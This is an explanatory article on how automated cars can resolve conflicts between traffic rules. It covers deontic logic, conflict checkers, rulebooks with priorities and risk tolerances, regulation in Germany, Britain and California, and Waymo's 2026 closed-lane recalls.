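The car can obey any two of the three rules at once, but not all three. Turning around would take it across the line, and it would have to stop before reversing. A better learned model would not help, because the filter would reject every trajectory it proposed.

A system with Mosaic's fallback, which brakes when every trajectory fails the check, would stop behind the van, breaking the rule on stopping. The fallback's designers decided, perhaps without noticing, that stopping is the least serious of the three violations. Engineers can make that decision explicit with a rulebook, which ranks the rules by priority.

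A program that reasons in classical logic can fail in the opposite way and permit everything. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate rules for care robots into classical logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. Their robot acts when its rules and observations together entail an obligation to act. Statements entail a conclusion if it is true in every situation where all the statements are true. If the statements contradict one another, no such situation exists, so they entail every conclusion. A car that reasoned this way about the van could derive obligations both to stop and to drive on, and would have no reason to prefer either.

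### Letting a specific rule defeat a general one

Defeasible deontic logic avoids this outcome when the clash is between a rule and its exception. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds only until a stronger rule overrides it. The white-line rule needs two entries and a ranking:

*r*<sub>1</sub>: solid line ⇒ [F] cross

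*r*<sub>2</sub>: solid line, stationary vehicle ahead, road clear ⇒ [P] cross

*r*<sub>2</sub> > *r*<sub>1</sub>

[F] marks a prohibition and [P] a permission. When a van blocks the lane and nothing is coming, both rules apply, but *r*<sub>2</sub> defeats *r*<sub>1</sub>, so the car may cross. If a lorry is approaching, only *r*<sub>1</sub> applies and the car has to wait. The ban on stopping in the lane then needs its own exception.

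Bhuiyan and colleagues did this by hand for Queensland's overtaking rules. In their main example, a program checks whether an automated car in a driving simulator may overtake a long vehicle that is signalling a right turn and carries a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. Under rule 143(2), a driver must not pass such a vehicle on the right "unless it is safe to do so". The researchers divided this rule and four related ones into 38 statements, such as "the vehicle is turning right", which the program evaluates every twentieth of a second. At the moment they examine, the program has established that overtaking is safe, but it has no fact showing a clear view of approaching traffic. It therefore prohibits overtaking, and permits it only when that fact is added.

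The missing fact led to caution here, but its effect depends on how the programmer words the condition. Sartor and colleagues let a vehicle enter a junction on green if "it is not the case that" it must give way to another vehicle. Their rules run in Prolog, a logic programming language that treats any statement it cannot prove as false. If the car has not detected an approaching motorcycle, it cannot prove a duty to give way, so the rules let it enter. Sartor and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation by assuming that the sensor readings are correct, but it can still occur at a real junction.

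Programmers can also misread the word "unless". Troquard and colleagues explain that people are tempted to read "A unless B" as "A if and only if not B", when it logically means only "if not B, then A". Rule 143(2) therefore forbids passing when it is unsafe but doesn't grant permission when it is safe, as the mistaken reading would. In the Queensland example, where overtaking was safe but the view was not clear, that reading would have made one rule permit the car to overtake while another prohibited it. An engineer who found this conflict might look for a fault in the traffic code, although the translator had introduced it.

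Bhuiyan and colleagues compared their program's judgments with those of 32 licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors. The researchers made 40 simulated overtaking manoeuvres, some clearly legal or illegal and others close to a threshold. If the safe distance was 10 metres, for instance, a 20-metre gap was a clear case and an 11-metre gap was borderline. Ten people judged each manoeuvre from video. They agreed with the program on legality 84% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones.

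The researchers had expected agreement near 100% in clear cases and 50% in borderline ones, and they call the method promising. The borderline result is unsurprising, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. The clear cases are more worrying, because about one judgement in six disagreed with the program. The researchers suspect that some drivers do not know the law, but the program may also have encoded it wrongly, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. The method also does not yet run in real time.

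Defeasible logic can resolve only conflicts for which someone has written an exception and a ranking. If a fallen tree rather than a van blocks the lane, *r*<sub>2</sub> does not apply because a tree is not a stationary vehicle, so the car waits behind it. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, neither defeats the other and the program reaches no conclusion. The logic also takes its 38 true-or-false statements as given, so it does not catch errors from a faulty test for the centre of the road.

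### Searching for conflicts before the car drives

Engineers want to find any missing ranking between rules before a car is on the road. The 38 statements from Queensland's overtaking rules can in principle combine in about 275 billion ways. Many of those combinations are impossible, but the rest are still far too many for a person to check, so researchers have built tools that search for conflicts automatically.

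*Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) describes one such tool. People write rules in a restricted language built from words such as "when", "then", "unless" and "within", and the tool translates them into a mathematical model of events and clock ticks. A model checker, a program that explores the behaviours a model allows, then looks for conflicting or redundant rules.

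In that language, the ambulance problem might look like this:

- when AmbulanceBehind and noRoomAside then CrossStopLine within 10 seconds
- when RedLight then not CrossStopLine within 30 seconds

The second rule forbids the car to cross for 30 seconds after the light turns red. If the ambulance arrives 5 seconds into the red phase, the car must cross by second 15 but may not cross before second 30, so the rules conflict. If it arrives at second 25, the car can obey both by crossing between seconds 30 and 35. Whether the rules conflict depends on timing, which a person comparing the two sentences could easily overlook.

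If the engineer had called the required action ClearLane instead of CrossStopLine, a checker given only these two rules would find no conflict, because it would lack the premise that a car can clear this lane only by crossing the line. The three rules about the van have the same weakness. They forbid crossing, stopping and touching, and logically a car can refrain from all three. The rules contradict one another only when someone adds the premise that a car in that lane must do at least one of these things, which follows from the width of the street. Troquard and colleagues make a similar point with "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome", which people take to exclude her being in both cities because they already know that nobody can be in two places at once.

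A conflict detector therefore finds contradictions only among the rules and facts it is given. It will miss conflicts that arise from geometry or physics nobody has encoded, and it won't flag a mistranslated rule that is consistent with the others. When it does find a conflict, a person still has to decide which rule should yield. Yaman and colleagues tried their tool on a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress, using rules that lawyers and ethicists helped write. A traffic code has many more rules, and its conflicts depend much more on the exact positions of moving objects, so these trials are weak evidence that the tool would work on one.

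A shared vocabulary would reduce the naming problem. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which several people encoded the same legislation and produced very different formulas. These people agreed much more once they adopted common names and a common method.

### Whether a car may break a rule on purpose

Even after this work, a car will sometimes be in a situation like the fallen tree, where it can continue only by breaking a rule. One view is that it must then stop and leave the decision to a person.

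Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act comes close to this view. The government's original draft of that section, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a driverless car to be able to obey the traffic rules without help. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. A parliamentary committee recommended defining that condition as a standstill at the safest possible place.

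The car must then send its "technical supervisor", a person connected to it by radio, proposed manoeuvres for continuing the trip and the data needed to decide whether to release one. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, the minimal risk condition. The draft also requires the vehicle's keeper to record the number and times of these releases, so the authorities can find out how often cars needed them.

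At the fallen tree, the car would stop, propose crossing the line and wait for an answer. The procedure is less strict than it first appears, since it seems to let the car break the rule as long as a person takes responsibility. Its main drawback is delay. If the supervisor needs a minute and the road carries 600 vehicles an hour in that direction, ten vehicles, possibly including an ambulance, will be queuing behind the car by the time it moves. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example just beyond a bend.

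Sartor and colleagues make an argument that supports involving a person. Human drivers weigh a possible violation when they face it, whereas a manufacturer has to settle an automated car's general behaviour when building it. A driver who crosses the line to pass a tree is deciding about one road, but a manufacturer who programs this behaviour applies it to every car in the fleet, including those that will mistake a shadow for a tree.

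The opposing view is that an automated car should do what a careful and competent human driver would do, which may occasionally mean breaking the letter of a rule. Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), uses this standard, requiring the government to frame its principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also treats a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

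The standard gives a manufacturer a basis for arguing that a particular violation was sensible, but it does not settle that argument in advance or give cars a licence to break rules. An acceptably low risk allows for errors, but a car that crosses the line at every fallen tree does so by policy rather than by mistake. In its June 2026 consultation, the government proposes to judge vehicles by five kinds of behaviour, including "obeying traffic rules". When it asked earlier what careful and competent driving involves, some respondents said it included obeying all road traffic laws and the Highway Code.

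The standard is also vague. Members of the public in government workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. According to the consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Under that version, a regulator could show such drivers a video of the fallen tree and ask what they would do. If nearly all of them would check for oncoming traffic and drive round it, a car would meet the standard by doing the same, but not by waiting for a supervisor.

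The dispute hardly matters for the parked van, because the Highway Code's exception already allows the car to pass when the road is clear. It matters when a sensible driver would break a rule that has no written exception. Lawmakers could reduce the number of these cases by adding exceptions, such as one for fallen trees, but they would have to anticipate each case. In the remaining cases, the German procedure is easier to defend when the car can stop safely and nobody is in a hurry. It works badly for the ambulance, because a minute spent waiting for the supervisor may be too long.

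Sartor and colleagues handle violations more like courts do with human drivers. In their simulation, monitoring programs record apparent violations and the vehicle's reasons for acting. Other programs, called validators, later determine whether each violation is punishable or falls under an exception. Sartor and colleagues want the same code of conduct for human and automated drivers, so crossing a line to avoid a tree would have to be justified on the same grounds in either case.

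Under rules from April 2026, police in California can also cite a company when one of its driverless cars commits a traffic violation. Since there is no driver to fine, the consequences fall on the organisation that chose the car's behaviour. This gives companies a reason to avoid violations, but a weak one if the penalty is small compared with the cost of delays, because a company could then treat citations as an operating expense. The company also still has to decide what the car should do at the tree before it leaves the depot, because a citation comes only after a violation.

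## Ranking rules when they cannot all be kept

When every possible movement breaks a rule, as at the fallen tree, the planner needs a way to choose the least bad movement. Engineers can weight the violations and add them up, put the rules in a strict order of importance, or use a rulebook, which ranks some rules against one another and leaves other pairs unranked. All three methods need a number for the size of each violation, such as a robustness value.

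### Adding up the violations

A weighted sum multiplies the size of each violation *r* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

cost = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

The planner follows the trajectory with the lowest cost. This is the most common method, according to Halder and colleagues, and it fits easily into standard optimisation software.

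Its weakness is that small violations add up. Suppose an engineer sets four penalties, none of which looks absurd on its own: 100 points for hitting a cyclist, 40 for crossing the centre line, 35 for braking hard and 30 for passing a parked car too closely. A cyclist then falls in front of the car, which can avoid him only by committing all three of the lesser violations. Their penalties total 105 points, more than the penalty for hitting him, so the planner chooses to hit him.

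Raising the collision penalty to 10,000 solves only part of the problem. The car now avoids the cyclist if a collision is otherwise certain. But if driving on carries only a 1% chance of hitting him, the expected penalty is 100 points, and the planner again chooses that risk over the three minor violations. With a penalty of a million points, the planner would commit all three violations to avoid a collision risk of about one in 9,000, and it would brake hard for many things that a sensible driver ignores. Halder and colleagues add that good weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

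### Putting the rules in a strict order

Under a strict, or lexicographic, order, the planner compares trajectories on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie. If avoiding collisions comes first, the planner prefers crossing any number of lines to hitting a cyclist.

Under a strict order, a trivial gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one trajectory has violations of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second, and another has 3.006 and 2. A strict order ranks the first trajectory higher. If the first number were metres of missing clearance and the second were km/h over the speed limit, the car would exceed the limit by 100 km/h instead of 2 to gain one millimetre of clearance.

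Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into levels. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a higher one. Two trajectories on the same level tie, so they are compared on the next rule.

Their running example has a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane and three rules, in the order collision, progress, lane keeping. Collision has levels 0 and 1, progress has levels 0 to 6, and lane keeping has levels 0 to 3. The planner combines them into one number:

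score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

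This is a weighted sum that behaves like a strict order. Lane keeping can contribute at most 3 points, which is less than one step of progress, and the two together can contribute at most 27, which is less than a collision. This works only because each rule has a highest level. The cyclist example had no cap on the total of the minor penalties.

Levels also have drawbacks. Two nearly identical violations can fall on opposite sides of a boundary between levels, and then the trivial difference still decides the planner's choice. Halder and colleagues show that adding levels brings the planner's choices closer to those of the original strict order, and so back towards trading 100 km/h for a millimetre. In their driving tests, the collision rule had only two levels, "no" and "yes", so it did not distinguish an unavoidable crash at 5 km/h from one at 50 km/h, although they note that engineers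 could choose finer levels.

### What a rulebook is

A strict order also requires deciding which of any two rules takes priority, even when nobody has a considered view. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) drop this requirement in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, and say its cars used the method.

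Censi and colleagues define a rule as a function that assigns a number, zero or more, to each possible outcome. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit, the number might be the seconds spent above it, or those seconds multiplied by the greatest excess, so that a car with a good reason to speed still does so as briefly and as little as it can. For collisions, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

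No outcome is forbidden outright, so a rulebook, unlike a set of hard constraints, always has a least bad outcome to offer.

A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority relation between them. One rule may rank above another, two may have equal rank, or the pair may have no ranking at all. Priorities carry over, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. The rulebook then compares outcomes as follows:

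*Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.*

If x does worse than y on a rule, x can therefore rank at least as high as y only if it does better on a more important rule. If x and y each do worse on some rule without doing better on a more important one, the rulebook does not determine which is better.

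### Four ways to deal with a blocked lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane. Trajectory *a* stops at the obstacle. Trajectory *b* squeezes past it within the lane. Trajectories *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary to keep their distance from it, and *d* is the longer of the two. The first three of the four rules score 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the last measures the length of the path.

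| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance both lie between them, but neither ranks above the other.

Trajectory *b* ranks above *a* because it does better on blockage, which outweighs its extra length. Trajectories *c* and *d* rank above *a* for the same reason, even though they also leave the lane. *c* and *d* differ only in length, so *c*, the shorter one, ranks higher.

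Trajectories *b* and *c* cannot be ranked against each other. Trajectory *b* is worse on clearance, and the two are equal on blockage, the only rule above clearance. Trajectory *c* is worse on lane keeping and does no better than *b* on any rule above that. Trajectories *b* and *d* are also unranked. Under the rulebook, neither *a* nor *d* can be the best choice, and the car's developer has to decide between *b* and *c*.

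A developer can settle the matter by ranking the two middle rules:

| Priority order | Resulting order of trajectories | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, length | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* | Squeezes past inside its lane |
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, length | *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* | Crosses the boundary and keeps its distance |

Both orders preserve the priorities already set in the rulebook. Censi and colleagues also ran both on nuTonomy's research platform, with a parked vehicle as the obstacle and a clearance rule that measured the shortfall in metres. The planned path stayed in the lane under the first order and crossed the lane boundary under the second.

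Suppose the car should leave 1 metre beside a parked vehicle, but the lane allows only 0.6. If staying in the lane ranks higher, the car passes with a gap 0.4 metres too small, whereas if clearance ranks higher, it crosses the line by 0.4 metres. Many drivers would compromise by crossing the line slightly and leaving a little less than 1 metre. Neither ranking allows this, because the higher rule must be met as fully as possible before the lower one counts.

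### Extending a rulebook without undoing it

Censi and colleagues define three operations for making a rulebook more specific:

- Priority refinement ranks one rule above another where the rulebook had left the pair open, as in the blocked lane.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one. The merged violation may be a weighted sum or any other formula that rises whenever either of the original violations rises.
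- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that if the original rulebook ranks one outcome strictly above another, a rulebook refined by any of these operations does too. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could extend it with these operations without contradicting it.

Aggregation makes the compromise beside the parked vehicle possible. Suppose lane keeping and clearance have equal rank, and the merged rule adds the squares of the two violations. Staying in the lane leaves the clearance 0.4 m short, for a total of 0.4² = 0.16. Leaving the full metre puts the car 0.4 m outside the lane, which gives the same total. Moving 0.2 m out of the lane and leaving the clearance 0.2 m short gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the merged rule prefers the compromise. Aggregation therefore reintroduces weights and formulas, but only between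 rules that someone has judged equally important. A smoother ride still cannot make up for putting a cyclist at risk, because those two rules would be on different levels.

Augmentation is of limited use for new laws. A rule added at the bottom ranks below passenger comfort, which is too low for a rule such as a new minimum distance from cyclists. A rule inserted higher up may reverse existing preferences, so developers have to re-examine the old cases. The proof makes it safe to add local habits and preferences, but an important amendment to the traffic code still requires that re-examination.

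The number of pairs to rank also grows quickly with each added rule. In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, far too many to debate one by one. The researchers propose sorting the rules into about a dozen ordered groups, which would reduce the main decisions to ranking 66 pairs of groups.

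### Hitting the object ahead to avoid blame

The most contentious ranking in the 2019 paper concerns unavoidable crashes, such as when a car cannot stop before it reaches an object in its lane and would hit an oncoming vehicle if it swerved. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two. Avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. They present this as the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

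The researchers tested this ranking with a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. They limited the car's braking to 3.5 m/s², so it needed 9.5²/7 = 12.9 metres to stop. They measured the size of a violation by the car's expected speed on impact. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and it would hit the other vehicle more slowly. With fault ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

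The main objection to ranking blame first is that blame and injury are different things, so this order may protect the manufacturer at the expense of the person in the road, who may have done nothing reckless. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions an incident in Romania where a Tesla swerved to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road and collided with an oncoming car. If a court would have blamed the Tesla for the head-on collision but not for hitting the fallen person, a rulebook with fault at the top would have required the car to drive into the person.

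Defenders of the ranking can reply that a swerve moves the danger to people who were obeying the rules and had no reason to expect it. Oncoming drivers rely on others to stay on their own side, and they could rely on this less if a fleet's cars left their lane whenever they predicted a slightly milder crash. The prediction may also be wrong. If the object ahead turns out to be a plastic bag, the swerve causes a crash that staying in the lane would have avoided.

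This is a good argument for making cars reluctant to swerve, but not for ranking fault above serious injury. A better rulebook would put harm to people first and use fault to choose between crashes that are about equally harmful. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their own outline of a full rulebook. But if the harm rule measures kinetic energy exactly, two crashes will almost never tie, so fault will almost never affect the choice. Someone has to decide how large a difference in expected harm justifies a swerve, for instance by sorting harm into levels, as Halder and colleagues do with other violations.

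### When some risk always remains

So far each trajectory has had a known outcome. In traffic the planner has only probabilities, which create a problem for whichever rule ranks first. Driving past people on a pavement always carries some risk that one of them will step out. If avoiding collisions ranks first and less risk is always better, the planner will always choose a slower or wider path, however little it reduces the risk, and the rules on lanes, comfort and progress will never affect the choice.

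Wongpiromsarn's answer is to give each rule a risk measure and a tolerance. The risk measure condenses the possible violations into one number, such as their average or the worst case. The tolerance γ is the amount of risk that counts as acceptable:

violation under uncertainty = max(risk − γ, 0)

All trajectories within the tolerance score zero and tie, so the next rule can decide between them.

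In the paper's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a group of pedestrians is walking along the pavement 25 metres ahead. It is very unlikely that one of them will step into the road, but slowing down makes it likelier, because someone who wants to cross may think the car is giving way. The paper assumes these probabilities:

| Response | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Speed on impact if one does | Lower-priority violations |
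|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed and position | 0.1% | 15 m/s | none |
| Slow down gently, at 1 m/s² | 1.0% | 13.2 m/s | slows traffic a little |
| Brake to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 2.0% | no impact | blocks traffic, uncomfortable |
| Keep the same speed, 1 metre further out | 0.1% | no impact | leaves the lane position by 1 metre |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below both, with no ranking between them. If no risk is acceptable, stopping and moving over tie on the collision rule. Stopping then ranks higher because it keeps the car in its lane, so the car would stop beside every group of pedestrians it met.

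Changing the tolerances can lead the same rulebook to any of the four responses. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car drives on unchanged. Otherwise, it stops if the lane rule allows less than a metre of deviation, and moves over if the rule allows a metre or more.

Slowing down gently ranks first under an odder setting, in which the planner considers only the worst case, tolerates an impact at 13.2 m/s but not at 15 m/s, and allows less than a metre of deviation. Slowing down is then within the collision tolerance and disturbs traffic less than stopping does. But it makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping the same speed does, and the average squared impact speed is almost eight times as high (1.75 against 0.225). A worst-case measure doesn't account for how likely the worst case is, so it can favour a response that makes a collision more likely.

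Another measure, conditional value at risk, averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1%, keeping the same speed scores 22.5 and slowing gently scores 175. The measure reflects both how bad rare outcomes are and how often they happen, so it is a more sensible choice for collisions.

The tolerances let the lower rules affect what the car does, but choosing those tolerances is much of the ethical decision. A car that passed 100 such groups a day and accepted a 0.1% chance of hitting someone each time would hit someone about every ten days. The paper's probabilities are only illustrative, but a tolerance that looks reasonable in a single scene could be far too high over a year of driving. This suggests that a regulator should limit the risk per hour or per mile and derive the tolerance for each encounter from that limit.

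Wongpiromsarn also proves a property that helps explain decisions. If another trajectory had less excess risk on one rule, the chosen trajectory must do better on some other rule of no lower priority, in at least some of the possible situations. An investigator can therefore ask which rule that was and check whether the reason is acceptable.

### Ranking trajectories fast enough to drive

A planner has to apply its ranking many times a second. Planners traditionally handle a strict order by solving one optimisation problem per rule. The planner minimises violation of the highest-ranked rule, then holds it at that value while minimising violation of the second, and so on, so each problem has one more constraint than the last.

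Halder and colleagues compared this method with their single combined score on 1,750 scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic scenarios. They used 12 rules, from the car's physical limits and collision avoidance at the top to keeping to a schedule at the bottom. The rule-by-rule method took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the combined score, and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes. Where both methods found a solution, the results were nearly identical.

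This is a large improvement but still too slow for a car. The planner divides time into steps of 0.2 seconds, so by the time it had a plan, the car would be almost two steps further on, or 5 metres at 30 mph. The search tries random variations of the car's steering and acceleration, so it cannot guarantee the best trajectory. Compared with five other search methods, it found an equally good or better trajectory in 74% to 93% of the scenes.

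In one detailed test at a busy junction, an ambulance came up behind the car as it waited to turn left. The car moved aside, returned to its lane once the ambulance had passed, and later braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The behaviour is sensible, but one scene shows only that the method can handle such a conflict. Halder and colleagues propose that a human operator or an automatic check should approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the car should make a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This resembles the German procedure and has the same drawback if the operator is slow.

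Wongpiromsarn's later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), uses the tolerances to save time. The algorithm works through the rules from highest to lowest priority. If any trajectories are within a rule's tolerance, it keeps them all and moves to the next rule. It searches for the safest trajectory under that rule only if none are within the tolerance.

The test simulated a motorway merge in which the car had to move into a gap between two others within five seconds. The highest priority was avoiding a collision, followed by not forcing the car behind to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The starting trajectory met the collision tolerance but exceeded the tolerance for the rear car's braking by 0.28 m/s². The algorithm removed this excess in less than a millisecond and reached its final trajectory within 22 milliseconds, under the time limit of 50.

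These times leave out the risk measurements, which take the most computation. A simulator measures the risk of one trajectory by playing out how the other two drivers might respond, including late or not at all. The algorithm needed about 370 such measurements per run. If each took a millisecond, they would add more than a third of a second. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulator. That would be faster, but the ranking would then depend on a learned estimate of risk, and an error in the estimate could put a dangerous trajectory within the tolerance.

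The algorithm also gives a bound on how far its answer could be from the best one, which random search cannot do. The bound is valid if the engineer knows how sharply the risk can change when the trajectory changes slightly. In the merging test, the researcher estimated this from random pairs of trajectories and added a safety margin, so the bound is only as reliable as the estimate.

The tolerances in this test are also generous. The gap rule specifies three seconds but allows a shortfall of up to two, so a car that left a one-second gap would incur no penalty. A reader who saw only the list of priorities would think the car kept a three-second gap.

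### Who should set the order

A ranking can easily pass without discussion. Among the 12 rules in Halder and colleagues' test, for example, staying in the lane ranks above giving way at junctions. A car that could keep only one of the two would fail to give way rather than leave its lane, as long as it expected no collision. Many drivers would do the opposite. The order hardly matters in a test of computing speed, but on the road it would affect other people's right of way.

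Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They would let manufacturers settle the rest as implementation details. They regard the order of the rule groups as open, except that human safety comes first.

Researchers can base the order on public judgement by showing people two ways of driving through the same scene and asking which is better. Wongpiromsarn took the rulebook for the pedestrian example from earlier work that used such preference data, and reports that that work found people disagreed about the best way to drive. So a survey will not produce one order that everyone accepts.

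Majority voting does not always settle the disagreement. Suppose three people compare waiting behind an obstacle, squeezing past it and crossing the line:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | squeeze past | cross |
| 2 | squeeze past | cross | wait |
| 3 | cross | wait | squeeze past |

Two of the three prefer waiting to squeezing past, two prefer squeezing past to crossing, and two prefer crossing to waiting, so the majority preferences form a circle. A rulebook's ranking cannot be circular, so whoever writes the rulebook has to overrule one of the majorities.

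People may also answer a survey differently from how they would choose in traffic, and a ranking based on drivers' answers may not protect pedestrians. A majority that dislikes waiting could vote to rank the car's progress above pedestrians' comfort, or even above protecting them from a small risk. These are reasons for a regulator to treat survey results as evidence and not as a decision.

A partial order suits this kind of evidence better than a strict one. A regulator could rank the pairs of rules on which nearly everyone agrees, such as avoiding injury over staying in the lane, and leave open those on which reasonable people disagree, such as lane keeping against clearance from a parked car. Manufacturers would still have to fill the gaps, because a car facing an obstacle needs a way to choose what to do. The regulator could require them to publish the completed order and the tolerances,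 since in the pedestrian example the tolerances alone determined whether the car stopped, swerved or drove on.

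## Situations the rules did not anticipate

A priority order helps only with rules that the software contains and recognises as relevant. Suppose a road crew closes a motorway lane with cones and an automated car drives between two of them. The software may have had no rule about cones, or it may have had a rule but failed to detect that these cones marked a closure. Or the car may have obeyed a worker's signal to keep out, then driven in once a lorry hid the worker. These failures look alike from the roadside, but a missing rule requires a new rule or new training data, an unrecognised closure requires better perception, and a forgotten command requires some form of memory.

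This distinction can be tested against several 2026 incidents involving Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in American cities. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect and how it was discovered. Waymo's recall reports fit the distinction in some cases, but in others the car apparently had a rule, recognised the situation and still responded wrongly.

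### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) covers most of the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six separate events |
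| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways |
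| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet |

Waymo reported that in the April events the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. For May, it reported that the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". This wording is the same in the version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June and the amended version of 2 July, by which time Waymo had written and installed a remedy. The filing therefore confirms that Waymo suspected wrong priorities as a cause, but not that they caused any particular one of the seven intrusions.

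The car may have entered the closed lane because its planner ranked the rules wrongly. If avoiding a collision with nearby traffic ranked above keeping out of closed lanes, and the planner tolerated no avoidable risk, a lorry drifting slightly towards the car could be enough to send it through the cones. The planner would also underestimate the danger beyond the cones, because a closure protects workers whom the car's sensors may not yet have detected. Waymo did not identify the "other hazards", so this is only one possible explanation.

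The June remedy addressed both explanations by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, without waiting for confirmation. Elliot Slade's account in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* shows why this was needed. His Waymo drove through a construction zone in May, and he told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car "sped up".

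The remedy did not prevent the autumn incidents. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" such lanes, which again points to a recognition problem. We cannot tell from this description whether the cars made the same mistake as in May or a new one that looks similar.

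### A roadblock that moves

California's regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), also cited an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo tried to pass police who were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains traffic breaks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in which a crew can remove debris or clear an accident. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, but the police then blocked that too.

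A missing rule for traffic breaks is a plausible explanation, because a planner normally treats a slow vehicle as something to overtake, and rules about emergency vehicles mostly concern ones that are parked or trying to get through. But the software may have had a rule for traffic breaks and failed to recognise this one, and the public accounts do not establish which happened.

Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California. He slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because an officer weaving across the road with lights on obviously did not want to be overtaken. He concludes that driving involves social behaviour as well as rules. Some planners consult a language model to try to make this kind of inference.

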